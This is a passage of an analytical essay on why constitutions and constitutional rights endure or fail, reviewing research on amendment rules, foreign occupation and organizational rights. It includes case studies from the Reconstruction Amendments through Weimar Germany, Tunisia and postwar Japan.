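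Constitutions ratified by the public tended to last longer in democracies but not in autocracies. This fits the theory, since citizens learn little about what others really support from a referendum that a dictator controls. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between democracies and autocracies was significant only at the 10% level, the loosest standard in common use, and governments may choose to hold referendums when they already expect broad support.

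Judicial review had a clearer effect, lowering the yearly risk by 43%. The researchers think this is because judges can reinterpret an old text to suit new conditions, so politicians have less need to replace it. They recorded only whether the constitution provided for review, so a court controlled by the president counted the same as an independent one.

The most striking result is that a constitution that was easy to amend had a 70% chance of reaching age fifty, compared with 13% for one that was hard to amend. "Easy" and "hard" here mean one standard deviation above and below the average ease of amendment. Under the model's assumptions, the harder-to-amend constitution faced nearly six times the yearly risk of ending. This fits the researchers' expectation that rulers would amend a flexible constitution instead of discarding it.

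Entrenching a reform by making it hard to change may fail to protect it. If nobody can adjust the rule, the people it frustrates may prefer to get rid of the whole constitution.

Later critics focused on how the researchers measured ease of amendment. The researchers first estimated how the chance of an amendment in a given year depended on the formal procedure, such as how many bodies had to agree and how large a majority they needed, and on the political and economic factors in the main model. They then set every factor except the procedure to its average and used the predicted chance of amendment as the measure of ease. They used this prediction instead of a count of amendments because the same pressures that lead to amendments also lead to replacement. The lifespan model uses the prediction as if it were observed data. The researchers acknowledged that they should have corrected the margins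 of error for this but had no straightforward way to do it.

Two of the three, Ginsburg and Melton, later cast doubt on the approach. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they found that the formal rule predicted amendments less well than "amendment culture", a country's shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable. No survey covers those attitudes worldwide, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy. They also found that published measures of amendment difficulty, including their own earlier one, were flawed and agreed poorly with each other. In *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (2019), Tarabar and Young note that measures of rigidity often fail to predict how frequently countries amend their constitutions, or even associate greater rigidity with more amendments.

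In *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, Contiades and Fotiadou (2016) welcomed the change of mind but questioned the new measure. They doubt that anyone can measure a culture, and think that counting past amendments leaves out most of what "culture" means. Their example is Greece, which requires a general election between two parliamentary votes on an amendment. Ginsburg and Melton treated the election as a chance for public opinion to shift. According to Contiades and Fotiadou, Greeks hardly consider the amendment when they vote, and the real obstacle is distrust between the parties. The same rule could be a formality in a country whose parties cooperate.

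Past amendment rates are also an imperfect measure of a country's attitude toward amendment. If a country copies its amendment procedure from one constitution to the next, a high rate under the old one may reflect an easy procedure rather than a relaxed attitude. Researchers using those rates would then wrongly attribute the procedure's effect to culture.

These arguments concern what makes countries amend their constitutions, and none is a direct retest of the link between easy amendment and survival. But they weaken the practical lesson that making amendment easier helps a constitution last. If formal procedures are a poor guide to how a constitution changes in practice, the gap between 70% and 13% may partly come from other differences between countries with easy and hard procedures. Copying an easy procedure into a country with deadlocked parties might not help its constitution survive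 at all.

Even if the 70% figure is right, it measures the survival of constitutions rather than the limits in them, because a constitution counts as surviving however much politicians amend it. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia used amendments in the 1990s and 2000s to lift limits on their re-election. In Peru and Venezuela, where legislatures blocked amendment, Alberto Fujimori and Hugo Chávez oversaw new constitutions instead. The count records three survivals and two endings, but all five countries relaxed their limits on re-election.

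The researchers had expected short, general constitutions to last longer because they leave more room to adapt, but longer texts did slightly better. Their 2009 book recommended specificity, flexibility and inclusion. Contiades and Fotiadou report that the legal scholars Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin criticised how the team measured specificity. The 2007 paper used the word count, but a text can be long because it covers many subjects without being precise about any of them.

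### What happens to constitutions adopted after a crisis

None of these results directly shows whether following a crisis makes a constitution last longer or shorter. The model includes coups, defeats and unrest during a constitution's life, but it has no general variable for the conditions in which a country adopted it. For example, Chile's 1973 coup counts as a shock to the constitution then in force, but the model does not test whether the constitution that General Augusto Pinochet's government introduced in 1980 was fragile because a coup had led to it. That constitution is still in force, heavily amended, decades after Chile returned to democracy.

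How the researchers dated events also makes the two questions harder to separate. They assumed that a coup could affect constitutions for two years. If a new government adopts a constitution the year after a coup and it fails within a year, the failure is partly attributed to the coup. Some of the measured effect of coups on old constitutions may therefore come from the fragility of new ones.

Two of the variables are more relevant to the question. One is movement towards democracy, which the researchers measured with Polity, a standard scale of how democratic a country is. Each point gained around the time of adoption was associated with a 4% lower hazard. A country that gained ten points would have a hazard about a third lower, a large effect if it is real, but the researchers called the support for it marginal. The effect almost disappeared when they left coups, wars and other shocks out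 of the model, and they warned that their method of filling in missing data could make weak results look stronger than they were.

Democratization is also a poor measure of crisis. A negotiated handover and a revolution can produce the same change in the score, while a constitution written by the winners of a coup will usually score zero or below. At most, the result suggests that crises that make a political system more democratic produce longer-lasting constitutions than crises that make it less democratic.

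The other variable is foreign occupation during drafting or in the two years before it. It had no detectable effect in the full model, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

A direct test looks feasible because the dataset already records when each constitution began and when each country suffered a coup, a defeat in war or a change of regime. Researchers could sort constitutions by what happened in the few years before adoption, leave out interim ones, and compare how long the rest lasted in countries of similar wealth and history.

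### Constitutions written under occupation

The team published separate constitutional lifespans for only one kind of rupture, foreign occupation. They read the history of about 1,600 international disputes that might have involved an occupation. They kept cases in which one or more foreign states controlled all of a previously independent country, and excluded colonies, partial occupations and territories run by the United Nations. That left 107 occupations in 59 countries.

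Most military occupations did not produce a constitution. *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2008) traces 42 constitutions to 26 of 107 occupations. Thirty date from the occupation itself and twelve from the years just after. Russia or the Soviet Union was the main occupier in fourteen cases, the United States in nine and France in eight.

Constitutions written under foreign occupation had an expected life of 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general. The figure falls to 5 if only the years after the occupier left are counted. Most ended before or soon after the occupier left, and half of the few that outlasted the occupation were gone within two years. Japan's 1946 constitution, the best-known example, is therefore not typical.

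Comparing 5 years with 17 exaggerates the difference, because it removes the protected years from one group and nothing from the other. Even the 13-year figure is hard to interpret. Some occupiers oversaw several constitutions in a row, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan, and each replacement counts as an early ending even though the same power remained in control. The occupied countries had also just been through invasion, which might have shortened the life of any constitution they adopted. Elkins and colleagues thought the general pattern held up in fuller models, but they found no clear effect of occupation in their 2007 model, which adjusted for other causes of instability.

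Occupiers transplanted less into these constitutions than people tend to assume, which weakens the expectation that the texts will fail because they are foreign. The researchers compared constitutions on 112 topics and calculated how often a pair either both covered a topic or both left it out. Occupied countries' constitutions matched the occupier's on 75% of topics, only a little above the 70% for other pairs of countries. They matched the country's own previous constitution on 80%, almost the same as for other new constitutions. But the measure shows only which topics a text covers. Japan's new constitution matched its imperial predecessor on 81% of topics, even though it moved sovereignty from the emperor to the people.

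The researchers favour an explanation based on enforcement, which builds on Weingast. If citizens expect a foreign army to punish anyone who breaks the rules, they have little reason to organise to defend those rules. They get no practice at it, so when the army leaves, a ruler can break the constitution and expect little resistance. Elkins and colleagues cite Cuba, whose 1902 constitution allowed the United States to intervene if democratic institutions failed. Cuban factions then refused to compromise because each hoped to bring the Americans in on its own side.

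Afghanistan and Iraq have since provided two more tests. As the theory would predict, Afghanistan's 2004 constitution fell with the government in August 2021, while American troops were leaving. Iraq's 2005 constitution looked weaker at the time of the research, because Sunni leaders had stayed out of the drafting and the country was close to civil war. Yet it was still in force after twenty years, longer than the median constitution lasts, despite an insurgency that at one point held a third of the country.

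The enforcement argument may apply beyond occupation. A reform that depends on an outside power, or on the attention a crisis brings, is vulnerable when that support ends, unless people inside the country have developed their own reasons to defend it.

### Lasting peace and lasting texts

Some research on constitutions after civil war has more hopeful results, but it measures whether war returns rather than how long the constitution survives. In a 2019 briefing paper for IDOS, a German research institute for development policy, Fiedler examined whether writing a constitution helps to prevent a return to war, whatever the text contains. The study used data from Elkins and colleagues to check whether countries adopted a new constitution in the first 15 years after a conflict. The conflict was significantly less likely to restart in countries that did, and longer drafting processes did more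 for peace than shorter ones.

IDOS describes a case that resembles a reform window. Many people blamed Kenya's election violence of 2007–08 on weak institutions and the concentration of power in the presidency. Nearly all politicians then backed constitutional reform, including some who had previously opposed it, and the country adopted a new constitution in 2010.

A country's constitution and its peace can last for different lengths of time. Colombia kept its constitution of 1886 for more than a century, through a major civil war and a decade of mass political killing. Nepal ended its civil war in 2006, adopted an interim constitution in 2007 and replaced it in 2015 after years of argument. The war has not resumed. Elkins and colleagues would count Nepal's interim constitution as a system that ended after eight years, while in Fiedler's terms the long process of replacing it was the kind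 that may help peace last.

The causation in Fiedler's result may also run partly the other way, because enemies who can agree on a constitution may already be less likely to fight. A country that goes back to war in its second year has also had little time to write a constitution, and drafting can continue for five years only if peace holds for most of that time. Unless a study compares countries that have been at peace for equally long, constitutions will appear to cause peace when peace was what allowed people to write them.

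Widner, in *Constitution Writing in Post-Conflict Settings*, counted more than 200 new constitutions over forty years in countries at risk of internal violence. Widner also collected data on how countries drafted their constitutions between 1975 and 2003, which provide the information on participation that Elkins and colleagues lacked. ConstitutionNet's *Database on Constitution‑Building Processes in Conflict‑Affected States* extends that work and follows each case through eight stages, from the first talks about a process to later amendments. Researchers could use it to test whether slow, inclusive drafting after a war helps the constitution last longer, as well as the peace.

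## Whether constitutional rights change what governments do

Elkins and colleagues counted a constitution as surviving even when the government ignored it, so the lifespans they measured are weak evidence of whether governments obey their constitutions. James Madison, who drafted the US Bill of Rights, worried that written guarantees of rights would be mere "parchment barriers".

Law professors Adam Chilton of the University of Chicago and Mila Versteeg of the University of Virginia used most of the world's constitutions to test whether constitutional rights change what governments do. They found that governments tend to treat people better where the constitution protects rights exercised through organizations, such as unions and churches. They mostly found no such link for rights that people exercise alone. The evidence covers short periods and cannot establish cause, and it does not separate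 rights adopted after an upheaval from other rights.

### How many promises governments keep

In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), Versteeg and David Law measured the gap between what constitutions promise and what governments do. They looked for 15 rights, from a ban on torture to gender equality in marriage, in 729 constitutions from 188 countries. *The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023) explains their formula. A country earns points only for the rights its constitution promises, up to one point each, depending on how well it protects that right in practice. Law and Versteeg then divide the total by the number of rights promised. A country that promises ten rights, fully respects four, half-respects two and ignores the rest scores 5 out of 10, or 0.5.

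*Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (Law, 2012) lists Sudan as the worst, followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the worst 25, although Busingye Kabumba, who teaches constitutional law in Kampala, had just called its 1995 constitution "an illusory law". European democracies have the best records in CIRI, the human rights dataset that supplied most of the scores for practice, according to *Empirical Constitutional Studies* (Dyevre, 2023).

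Law adds that countries that promise few rights do not score too badly, however they behave. That does not follow from the fraction alone, since a country that promised two rights and broke both would score zero. The ranking of the worst offenders presumably also reflects how many rights each country promised.

A high score does not show that the constitution made any difference, because the government might have respected the same rights without promising to. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo call this kind of weakness insignificance. To find out whether the text matters, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

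### Which rights go with better practice

Comparing countries that have a constitutional right with those that don't is difficult because countries choose which rights to adopt. A government that already tolerates unions gives up little by promising to, so countries with a right to unionize might treat unions better even if the right had no effect. The bias can also make a right look less effective than it is, since people who have lived under a government that tortures have the strongest reason to demand a ban.

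Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tested the effects of six political rights in 186 countries. According to the working paper, they accounted for the fact that countries choose which rights to adopt by matching countries that were similarly likely to have a particular right in their constitutions. They calculated that likelihood from each country's "ideal point", its general preference for constitutional rights in a given year, which they estimated from the rights countries had adopted since 1946.

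Suppose two countries each have a 60% chance of having a constitutional right to unionize, but only one has it. If that country treats unions better, a general fondness for rights cannot explain the difference. But a more specific cause could, such as a union movement powerful enough to put the right into the constitution and to protect itself without it. Dyevre notes that Chilton and Versteeg recognise that matching countries this way depends on "heroic assumptions".

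The 2016 study found that organizational rights were associated with better government practice, but individual rights were not. People exercise organizational rights through a standing body that can defend those rights, while they can exercise individual rights alone.

Chilton and Versteeg (2020), in *How constitutional rights matter*, extended the work to eight rights, using data on 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. Constitutional protection was associated with better government practice for the rights to unionize and to form political parties and for freedom of religion, but not for free speech, freedom of movement, the ban on torture, or the rights to education and health care.

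*Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights* reports that countries with a constitutional right to unionize treat workers' organizations slightly better than countries without one. Chilton and Versteeg also compared the five years before and after countries adopted the right, and found an improvement that began in the year of adoption. Over the same eleven-year periods, workers' rights gradually declined in countries that had not made this change to their constitutions. The difference remained positive and statistically significant when they adjusted for other factors that affect both whether a country adopts the right and how well it protects it.

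Improvement in the same year a country adopts the right is faster than we would expect if the right works through organizations. A new government could have written the right into the constitution and also stopped harassing unions. But such a government would probably allow more speech too, and practice on free speech did not improve when countries adopted a right to it. A general change of regime is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the comparison is imperfect because different countries adopted the two rights at different times.

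### Why organizations might matter

Chilton and Versteeg build on Weingast's point that a government can ignore a limit unless enough people resist together. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, they argue that people first have to agree that the government has broken the constitution, which is hard when they disagree about, say, whether free speech covers hate speech. Each person then has to accept the burden of protesting or going to court without knowing whether others will join.

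A union helps with both parts. If the government bans strikes, the union notices immediately, because it can no longer do its work. It can tell its members that the ban violates the constitution, pay for a legal challenge and assure each member that the others will turn up to a protest. In the earlier example, this would make the farmers and the townspeople each think the other more likely to resist. If the union wins, more people join it, and the next breach becomes riskier for the government.

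Organizations also need to give their members a reason to stay between disputes. Linos (2021), in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, explains that unions, parties and religious groups offer members regular benefits that outsiders don't get, while a group that campaigns against torture can offer its donors little more than thanks. Legal recognition also helps, because it lets an organization open a bank account, sue, and keep its members' names from the government.

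Under this theory, having supporters is therefore not enough to make a right organizational. Newspapers have an interest in free speech, and hospitals in the right to health care, but Chilton and Versteeg do not count either right as organizational. As Dyevre summarises the argument, such bodies lack a loyal membership and the state can easily bring them into line. New groups may also be too weak to protect rights. In the book's Polish case study, protest groups that formed after the government began suppressing dissent could not stop the suppression. By the same reasoning, a right to have a person review an automated decision would be an individual right, since people can use it without belonging to an organization.

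The theory resembles policy feedback, with the organization acting as the law's supporters. Chilton and Versteeg think it can work even without democracy or independent courts, because many modern autocrats rely on the constitution for their own powers and want to appear to follow it. They compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a government down and occasionally make it give up, but they don't expect them to stop a determined government.

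### Telling people that a policy is unconstitutional

Individual rights may fail because people don't know when a policy violates the constitution, and so don't defend them. Chilton and Versteeg tested this with survey experiments in Turkey and the United States, described in *Popular Support for Constitutional Rights Violations*, a chapter of the 2020 book. In Turkey, they told some respondents that the government's ban on Wikipedia violated the constitution's free speech clause. In the United States, they told some that torturing terrorist suspects for information violated the Bill of Rights. They then measured whether this changed people's support for the policy or their willingness to act against it.

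The information barely affected support in either country. This suggests that ignorance of the constitution is not the main obstacle, though one statement in a survey is a weak treatment, especially on subjects people have argued about for years. The experiment also did not test the central part of the theory. A stronger experiment would test whether the source matters by giving respondents the same message from either a researcher or their own union or church.

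The Wikipedia ban ended in January 2020, after Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that it violated freedom of expression. An individual right can therefore prevail without a shift in public opinion. But the ban had lasted nearly three years, and an organization, the Wikimedia Foundation, had challenged it in court.

### When a constitution promises too much

Upheaval often gives the public a say in drafting a constitution, and the public tends to ask for many rights. After mass protests in 2019, Chile elected a convention whose draft constitution would have had one of the world's longest lists of rights. A few weeks before the 2022 referendum on the draft, Chilton and Versteeg surveyed 4,046 Chileans for *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (2025). Of those asked directly, 77% said that more constitutional rights were better.

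In an experiment within the survey, respondents imagined a country that already had a right to health care or gender equality and was about to add 5, 10, 15 or 20 other rights. They rated the effect on the existing right from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The average rating was 3.14 for health care and 3.60 for gender equality, and the number of added rights made little difference. Chileans still rejected the draft, so many of them presumably disliked it for other reasons.

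Chilton and Versteeg suspect that, contrary to public belief, putting more rights in a constitution can lead a government to respect rights less. A government with limited money cannot fulfil every right, and a longer list makes it easier to cite one right as a reason for violating another. To test this, they compared 23 new constitutions that contained at least 55 rights with 73 that contained fewer, using a general human rights score for each country from five years before adoption to ten years after. The two groups' scores moved in parallel before adoption. Afterwards, the countries with at least 55 rights did worse by 0.3 of a standard deviation, a modest but meaningful difference.

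The result depends partly on where they drew the line between long and short lists. The difference was negative at every dividing line they tried from the middle of the range upwards, but became statistically significant only when the long-list group was roughly the top third or smaller. They also had to leave out constitutions replaced within the ten years and most independence constitutions. Those exclusions make sense for their question, but they remove many of the constitutions that a study of ruptures would most need.

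Russia adopted a long list of rights in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its average human rights score fell from about −1.2 in the five years before to −1.8 in the ten years after. Chilton and Versteeg argue that Vladimir Putin's government later used some of the new rights against other rights. For example, officials invoked religious freedom against members of the punk group Pussy Riot, who received harsh sentences for a 2012 protest in a Moscow cathedral.

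The timing does not fit that explanation well. Putin came to power almost six years after Russia adopted the constitution, so more than half of the ten-year average comes from before his rule, a period that includes the first war in Chechnya. The Pussy Riot case falls outside the ten years. The interviews and court cases are better evidence than the fall in the score that officials can turn rights against each other.

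The Russian case also complicates the good result for freedom of religion. Linos notes that the Russian Orthodox Church was too powerful for Putin to challenge and for many years did not have to assert its rights. An organization that can defend its own right may do nothing to protect other people's, and in Russia the state used freedom of religion against critics. A right can therefore last in practice mainly for those who were already powerful.

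### How far to trust the results

The data on what governments do are the weakest. CIRI bases its scores on annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Gutmann and colleagues warn that comparing unadjusted scores over time can mislead. If investigators get better at finding torture, a country that tortures less may appear not to have improved. Chilton and Versteeg's control groups help if reporting became stricter everywhere at once, but not if investigators paid special attention to countries with new constitutions. They also surveyed 200 constitutional experts in 100 countries, but mainly to check which rights each country recognises, including those that judges have added to the text.

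The five-year limit in Chilton and Versteeg's study matters more for the question of durability. Linos objects that their theory doesn't allow for change over time. One generation of leaders may repeat the language of rights because foreign governments expect it, and the next may grow up believing it. Chilton and Versteeg accept that rights could take longer than five years to work, but reply that after a long delay it is hard to attribute an improvement to the constitution. This is a fair defence of their method, but their findings on individual rights then show only that adoption brings no quick improvement. A short study can also make a right look more secure than it is. Black men in the South voted in large numbers just after the Reconstruction Amendments, so a five-year study would have recorded a success and missed the later laws and violence that kept most of them from voting until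 the 1960s.

Linos also asks whether vague rights can help people coordinate. A rule that everyone must drive on whichever side of the road is safest would not tell drivers which side to use, and "everyone has a right to free speech" may not give much clearer guidance. If governments respect the right to unionize because a ban on unions is an obvious breach, clear wording could explain part of what Chilton and Versteeg attribute to organizations. Comparing precise and vague versions of the same right would help separate the two explanations.

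The Covid-19 pandemic offered a test of the theory in a crisis. Early on, Linos judged that freedom of religion and the right to unionize seemed somewhat less threatened than freedom of movement and the right to education. The right to form parties had held up less well than the other two organizational rights. This is weak support for the theory, because a virus gives governments a reason to restrict travel and close schools whether or not anyone organises to oppose these measures. A better comparison would look only at measures unrelated to the disease, such as Hungary's restrictions on transgender rights.

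Dyevre considers the book the strongest evidence so far on whether constitutional rights work, but would not treat its findings as settled until other researchers replicate them. The eight rights also leave out several important ones, including property, equal treatment and a fair trial.

### Rights adopted after a rupture

Nobody appears to have tested whether governments respect rights adopted after a rupture more or less than rights adopted in calm times. Chilton and Versteeg's data include many rights adopted after a rupture, since the number of constitutional rights rose fastest in the 1990s, after the Cold War, but they sorted countries by which rights each adopted and how many. A 2021 study by Katarzyna Metelska-Szaniawska comes closer. It measured the gap between what constitutions promised and what governments did for seven rights in post-socialist countries, but all of those countries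 had been through the collapse of a regime, so the study has no calm cases for comparison.

The data for a proper test already exist. Gutmann and colleagues' database covers 14 constitutional rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. Researchers could combine it with the dates that Elkins and colleagues collected for constitutions and crises to separate rights adopted within three years after a rupture from all others.

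Comparing practice before and after adoption would not be enough. A country emerging from dictatorship starts from a low level, and its practice may improve on every right, including those that the new constitution leaves out. The omitted rights can therefore serve as a baseline. In this invented example, 0 means that the government ignores a right and 1 that it fully respects it:

| | Before | Ten years later | Change |
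|---|---|---|---|
| After a rupture, right added | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After a rupture, right left out | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| In calm times, right added | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| In calm times, right left out | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Government respect for a right added to the constitution improves four times as much after a rupture as in calm times. But most of that improvement also occurs for the omitted right. Subtracting the improvement in the omitted right leaves 0.10 after a rupture and 0.05 in calm times. These figures may still overstate the effect of adding a right if drafters omitted the rights they least intended to respect.

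For this calculation, researchers would need the expert ratings of practice behind the database instead of its compliance scores. Gutmann and colleagues give a country 0.5 for any right its constitution leaves out, whatever the government does, so those scores cannot serve as the baseline. To measure durability, researchers would also have to follow each right for decades and record when practice fell back to its old level. They would have to keep countries that soon replaced their constitutions in the study, since dropping them could leave out the reforms that failed fastest.

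Chilton and Versteeg's theory predicts that a right to unionize adopted after a dictatorship will hold better where unions survived the dictatorship, as underground networks or in exile, than where workers had to build them from nothing. If the right held equally well in both cases, organizations would probably matter less than Chilton and Versteeg claim.

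## Rights charters after rupture and in calm times

Statistics cannot yet separate rights adopted after a rupture from rights adopted in calm times, but the histories of individual charters show how each kind survives or fails. This table covers five well-known charters that followed a rupture and two from calmer times:

| Charter | Who took part in making it | Legal protection | Position in late 2026 |
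|---|---|---|---|
| US Reconstruction Amendments, 1865–70 | Congress, at first without Southern members; Black men in the South from 1867 | Repeal needs three-quarters of the states | In force |
| Weimar constitution, 1919 | An elected assembly | Two-thirds votes in parliament | Gone, except for a few articles on religion |
| West Germany's Basic Law, 1949 | Delegates from state parliaments, under Allied supervision | Two-thirds votes in both houses; nobody may amend its core | In force, with more than 60 amendments |
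| Japan's constitution, 1947 | American officials, Japanese ministers and an elected parliament | Two-thirds votes in both houses and a referendum | In force, never amended |
| Tunisia's constitution, 2014 | An elected assembly | Two-thirds votes; nobody may amend some parts | Replaced in 2022 |
| Canada's Charter, 1982 | Federal and provincial governments, except Quebec's, after public hearings | Amendment needs most provinces, but legislatures can override some rights | In force, with growing use of the override |
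| UK Human Rights Act, 1998 | Parliament | None beyond that of an ordinary law | In force |

Scholars write about these cases because the charters succeeded or failed conspicuously, so the cases show what can happen to a charter but not how often it happens.

### The Reconstruction Amendments

After the American Civil War, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, the Fourteenth promised every person equal protection of the laws, and the Fifteenth barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Many white Southerners never accepted them. Congress proposed the Fourteenth while it was refusing to seat Southern members, and most of the former Confederate states had to ratify it before they could regain their seats. But Black men in the South began to vote in 1867 under army protection, and they helped elect the state governments that ratified the later amendments.

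Opponents never had the votes to repeal the amendments, but they found they could evade them. After the federal government withdrew its military support from the last Republican state governments in the South in 1877, Southern states used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. The tax and test laws didn't mention race, so they complied with the wording of the Fifteenth Amendment. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

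The courts did little to stop this. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), Giles, a Black man from Alabama, asked the Supreme Court to order officials to register him and thousands of others. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that if most white people in the state intended to keep Black people from voting, a name on a piece of paper would not defeat them. He told Giles to seek help from the political branches.

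Organised groups worked for decades to revive the right. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People won a ruling in 1944 against primary elections that only white people could vote in, and Black registration across the South rose from about 3% of adults in 1940 to around 40% in 1964. It remained very low where white resistance was strongest. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 then suspended literacy tests, sent federal officials to register voters and made the states with the worst records get federal approval before changing their election rules. The US Commission on Civil Rights, in its 1968 report *Political Participation*, gave these registration rates for Black people of voting age:

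| State | Before the Act | 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% |
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% |
| Georgia | 27.4% | 52.6% |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% |

The Fifteenth Amendment had the same wording in 1870, 1904 and 1967, so the text cannot explain why voter registration fell and then recovered. Registration was high when the federal government enforced the right and low when it did not. The amendment did give Congress the power to pass the 1965 Voting Rights Act, so a symbolic right can be useful to later reformers. But in this case they waited most of a century, and Congress acted only after another shock, the televised police attack on marchers at Selma, Alabama. The Supreme Court has since weakened enforcement by disabling the federal approval requirement in 2013 and making some discrimination claims harder to win in 2021.

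### Germany's two constitutions

Germany wrote a democratic constitution after losing each world war, so defeat alone cannot explain why the Weimar constitution failed and the Basic Law lasted. Public participation doesn't explain it either, because the public had less say in the Basic Law. German voters, including women for the first time in a national election, chose the assembly that wrote the Weimar constitution. In 1948, West German state parliaments chose the 65 delegates who wrote the Basic Law. The Western Allies reviewed the text, and voters did not get a referendum on it.

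The Weimar constitution had a long list of rights, but the president could suspend seven of them by emergency decree. President Paul von Hindenburg did so the day after the Reichstag fire of February 1933. In March, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was 444 to 94, more than the two-thirds required. The government had excluded the Communist members, and stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote. The Nazis never repealed the constitution, so it formally remained law for years after it had stopped restraining the government.

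The Weimar constitution had been losing its defenders before Hitler took office. In March 1920, trade unions and their allies called a general strike that helped defeat a military coup within days. In July 1932, the national government removed the elected government of Prussia, Germany's largest state, and union leaders decided not to strike. More than five million people were out of work, so strikers would have been easy to replace. Later that month, the Nazis and the Communists, who both wanted to end the republic, together won more than half the seats in parliament. This fits Weingast's theory well. The constitution hadn't changed, but resistance had become more dangerous and people had less reason to expect others to join in.

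The Basic Law provided for a court that could enforce West Germans' rights, the Federal Constitutional Court, which opened in 1951. Anyone who thinks the state has violated their basic rights can complain to it. Only about 2% of complaints succeed, but a successful one can void a law for everybody. The court has not always protected unpopular groups. In 1957 it upheld the Nazi-era version of a law against sex between men, and thousands more men went to prison before parliament relaxed the law in 1969.

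### Eternity clauses

The drafters in Bonn also barred any majority from passing amendments that would affect human dignity, the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states. This provision, Article 79(3), is what lawyers call an eternity clause. The German court has interpreted it narrowly and has never struck down an amendment under it. In 1970 the court upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the state tap people's telephones without telling them or letting them challenge the tapping in court. The clause may have deterred some proposals, but there is little evidence that it has been the Basic Law's main protection.

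Eternity clauses, which make parts of a constitution unamendable, appeal to people who have just reached a settlement and fear losing it. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, explains that drafters in countries emerging from conflict or authoritarian rule often use them to protect the basics of their deal, including presidential term limits, human rights, national territory, and either secularism or an official religion. Suteu's later book chapter, *Eternity in Post-Conflict Constitutions*, identifies three functions of these clauses after a conflict: they signal that the country accepts international norms, are meant to ensure that power changes hands, and insulate political and military elites.

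An eternity clause protects whatever a constitution's drafters agreed on, including any privileges they gave themselves. The government that issued Fiji's 2013 constitution had come to power in a coup, and the text gives people involved in coups an immunity that parliament may never remove. Turkey's generals oversaw the writing of its 1982 constitution, which made secularism unamendable. In 2008, Turkey's Constitutional Court relied on that clause to annul amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities, although 411 of the 550 members of parliament had voted for them. Suteu, in *Author Interview*, argues that eternity clauses have a greater and more insidious potential for abuse than scholars had recognised.

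Unamendable clauses have a poor record of making presidents leave office. Honduras banned presidential re-election and made the ban unamendable. Soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya in 2009 after opponents accused him of trying to get around it. In 2015, judges declared the ban inapplicable, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. The Republic of the Congo also had an unamendable limit of two terms, so President Denis Sassou Nguesso had the whole constitution replaced. An unamendable clause blocks only the amendment procedure, so a president can still get around it with friendly judges or a new constitution. Such clauses offer even less protection against foreign armies. Suteu points out that Ukraine had an unamendable guarantee of its territory when Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

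### Tunisia

Few countries have involved the public in writing a constitution as much as Tunisia did. After protesters drove out President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in January 2011, Tunisians elected an assembly that worked for more than two years and published several drafts. Two political assassinations nearly ended the process in 2013. The national trade union, the employers' federation, a human rights league and the lawyers' association then mediated between the parties, for which they later won the Nobel Peace Prize. The assembly approved the constitution in January 2014 with 200 votes out of 216. The constitution barred any amendment that would reduce the rights it guaranteed or extend the president's time in office.

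But Tunisia never set up the constitutional court that was supposed to enforce these rules. The constitution required the court within a year of the first parliamentary elections. Parliament had to choose four of the twelve judges, and by 2021 the parties had agreed on only one. In July that year, President Kais Saied used emergency powers to dismiss the prime minister and suspend parliament, although the constitution required parliament to stay in session during an emergency. Because the court didn't exist, members of parliament couldn't use their right to ask it after thirty days whether the emergency should continue.

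Saied then ruled by decree and put a new constitution to a referendum in July 2022. Officials reported that about 95% of voters approved it, on a turnout of around 30%. The old constitution's eternity clauses made no difference because Saied replaced the document instead of amending it.

Tunisia also had a strong trade union that might have resisted, with about a million members and a record of confronting governments. But the union did not oppose the suspension of parliament at first, and it let members vote as they liked in the referendum. Many Tunisians blamed parliament for a decade of weak growth and a severe wave of Covid-19, and crowds celebrated when Saied suspended it. Organizational rights may help people defend a constitution, but only if their organizations want to keep it.

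### Japan

Japan's constitution, which took effect in May 1947, seems at first to be the opposite of Tunisia's. American officials wrote the draft in about a week in February 1946, after a leak revealed that a Japanese committee planned to leave sovereignty with the emperor. None of the drafters was a constitutional scholar, according to Gluck (2019) in *Japan's Constitution Across Time and Space*. One of them, Beate Sirota Gordon, a 22-year-old civilian, collected foreign constitutions from Tokyo's libraries and used them to write a section on women's rights, including equal rights in marriage. Another, Milton Esman, predicted that the constitution would not outlast the occupation.

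The Japanese had more influence than this suggests. Their negotiators obtained a second chamber of parliament and removed a clause that gave the state ultimate ownership of all land. A newly elected parliament debated the text over several months and made small changes. Elkins and colleagues call the process collusion more than imposition, because both governments wanted to hide how much the Americans had written. Few people could read the archaic legal language of the previous constitution. The new one was in everyday Japanese, so citizens could more easily tell when a government was breaking it.

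Public acceptance of Japan's constitution grew after its adoption. A society set up to popularise the constitution distributed twenty million copies of a booklet about it, though Gluck doubts that such campaigns had much effect. In a 1967 government poll, 43% of respondents said that nobody had imposed the constitution on Japan, up from 31% in 1956. 56% thought it was a good constitution overall, although only 40% of respondents had read it.

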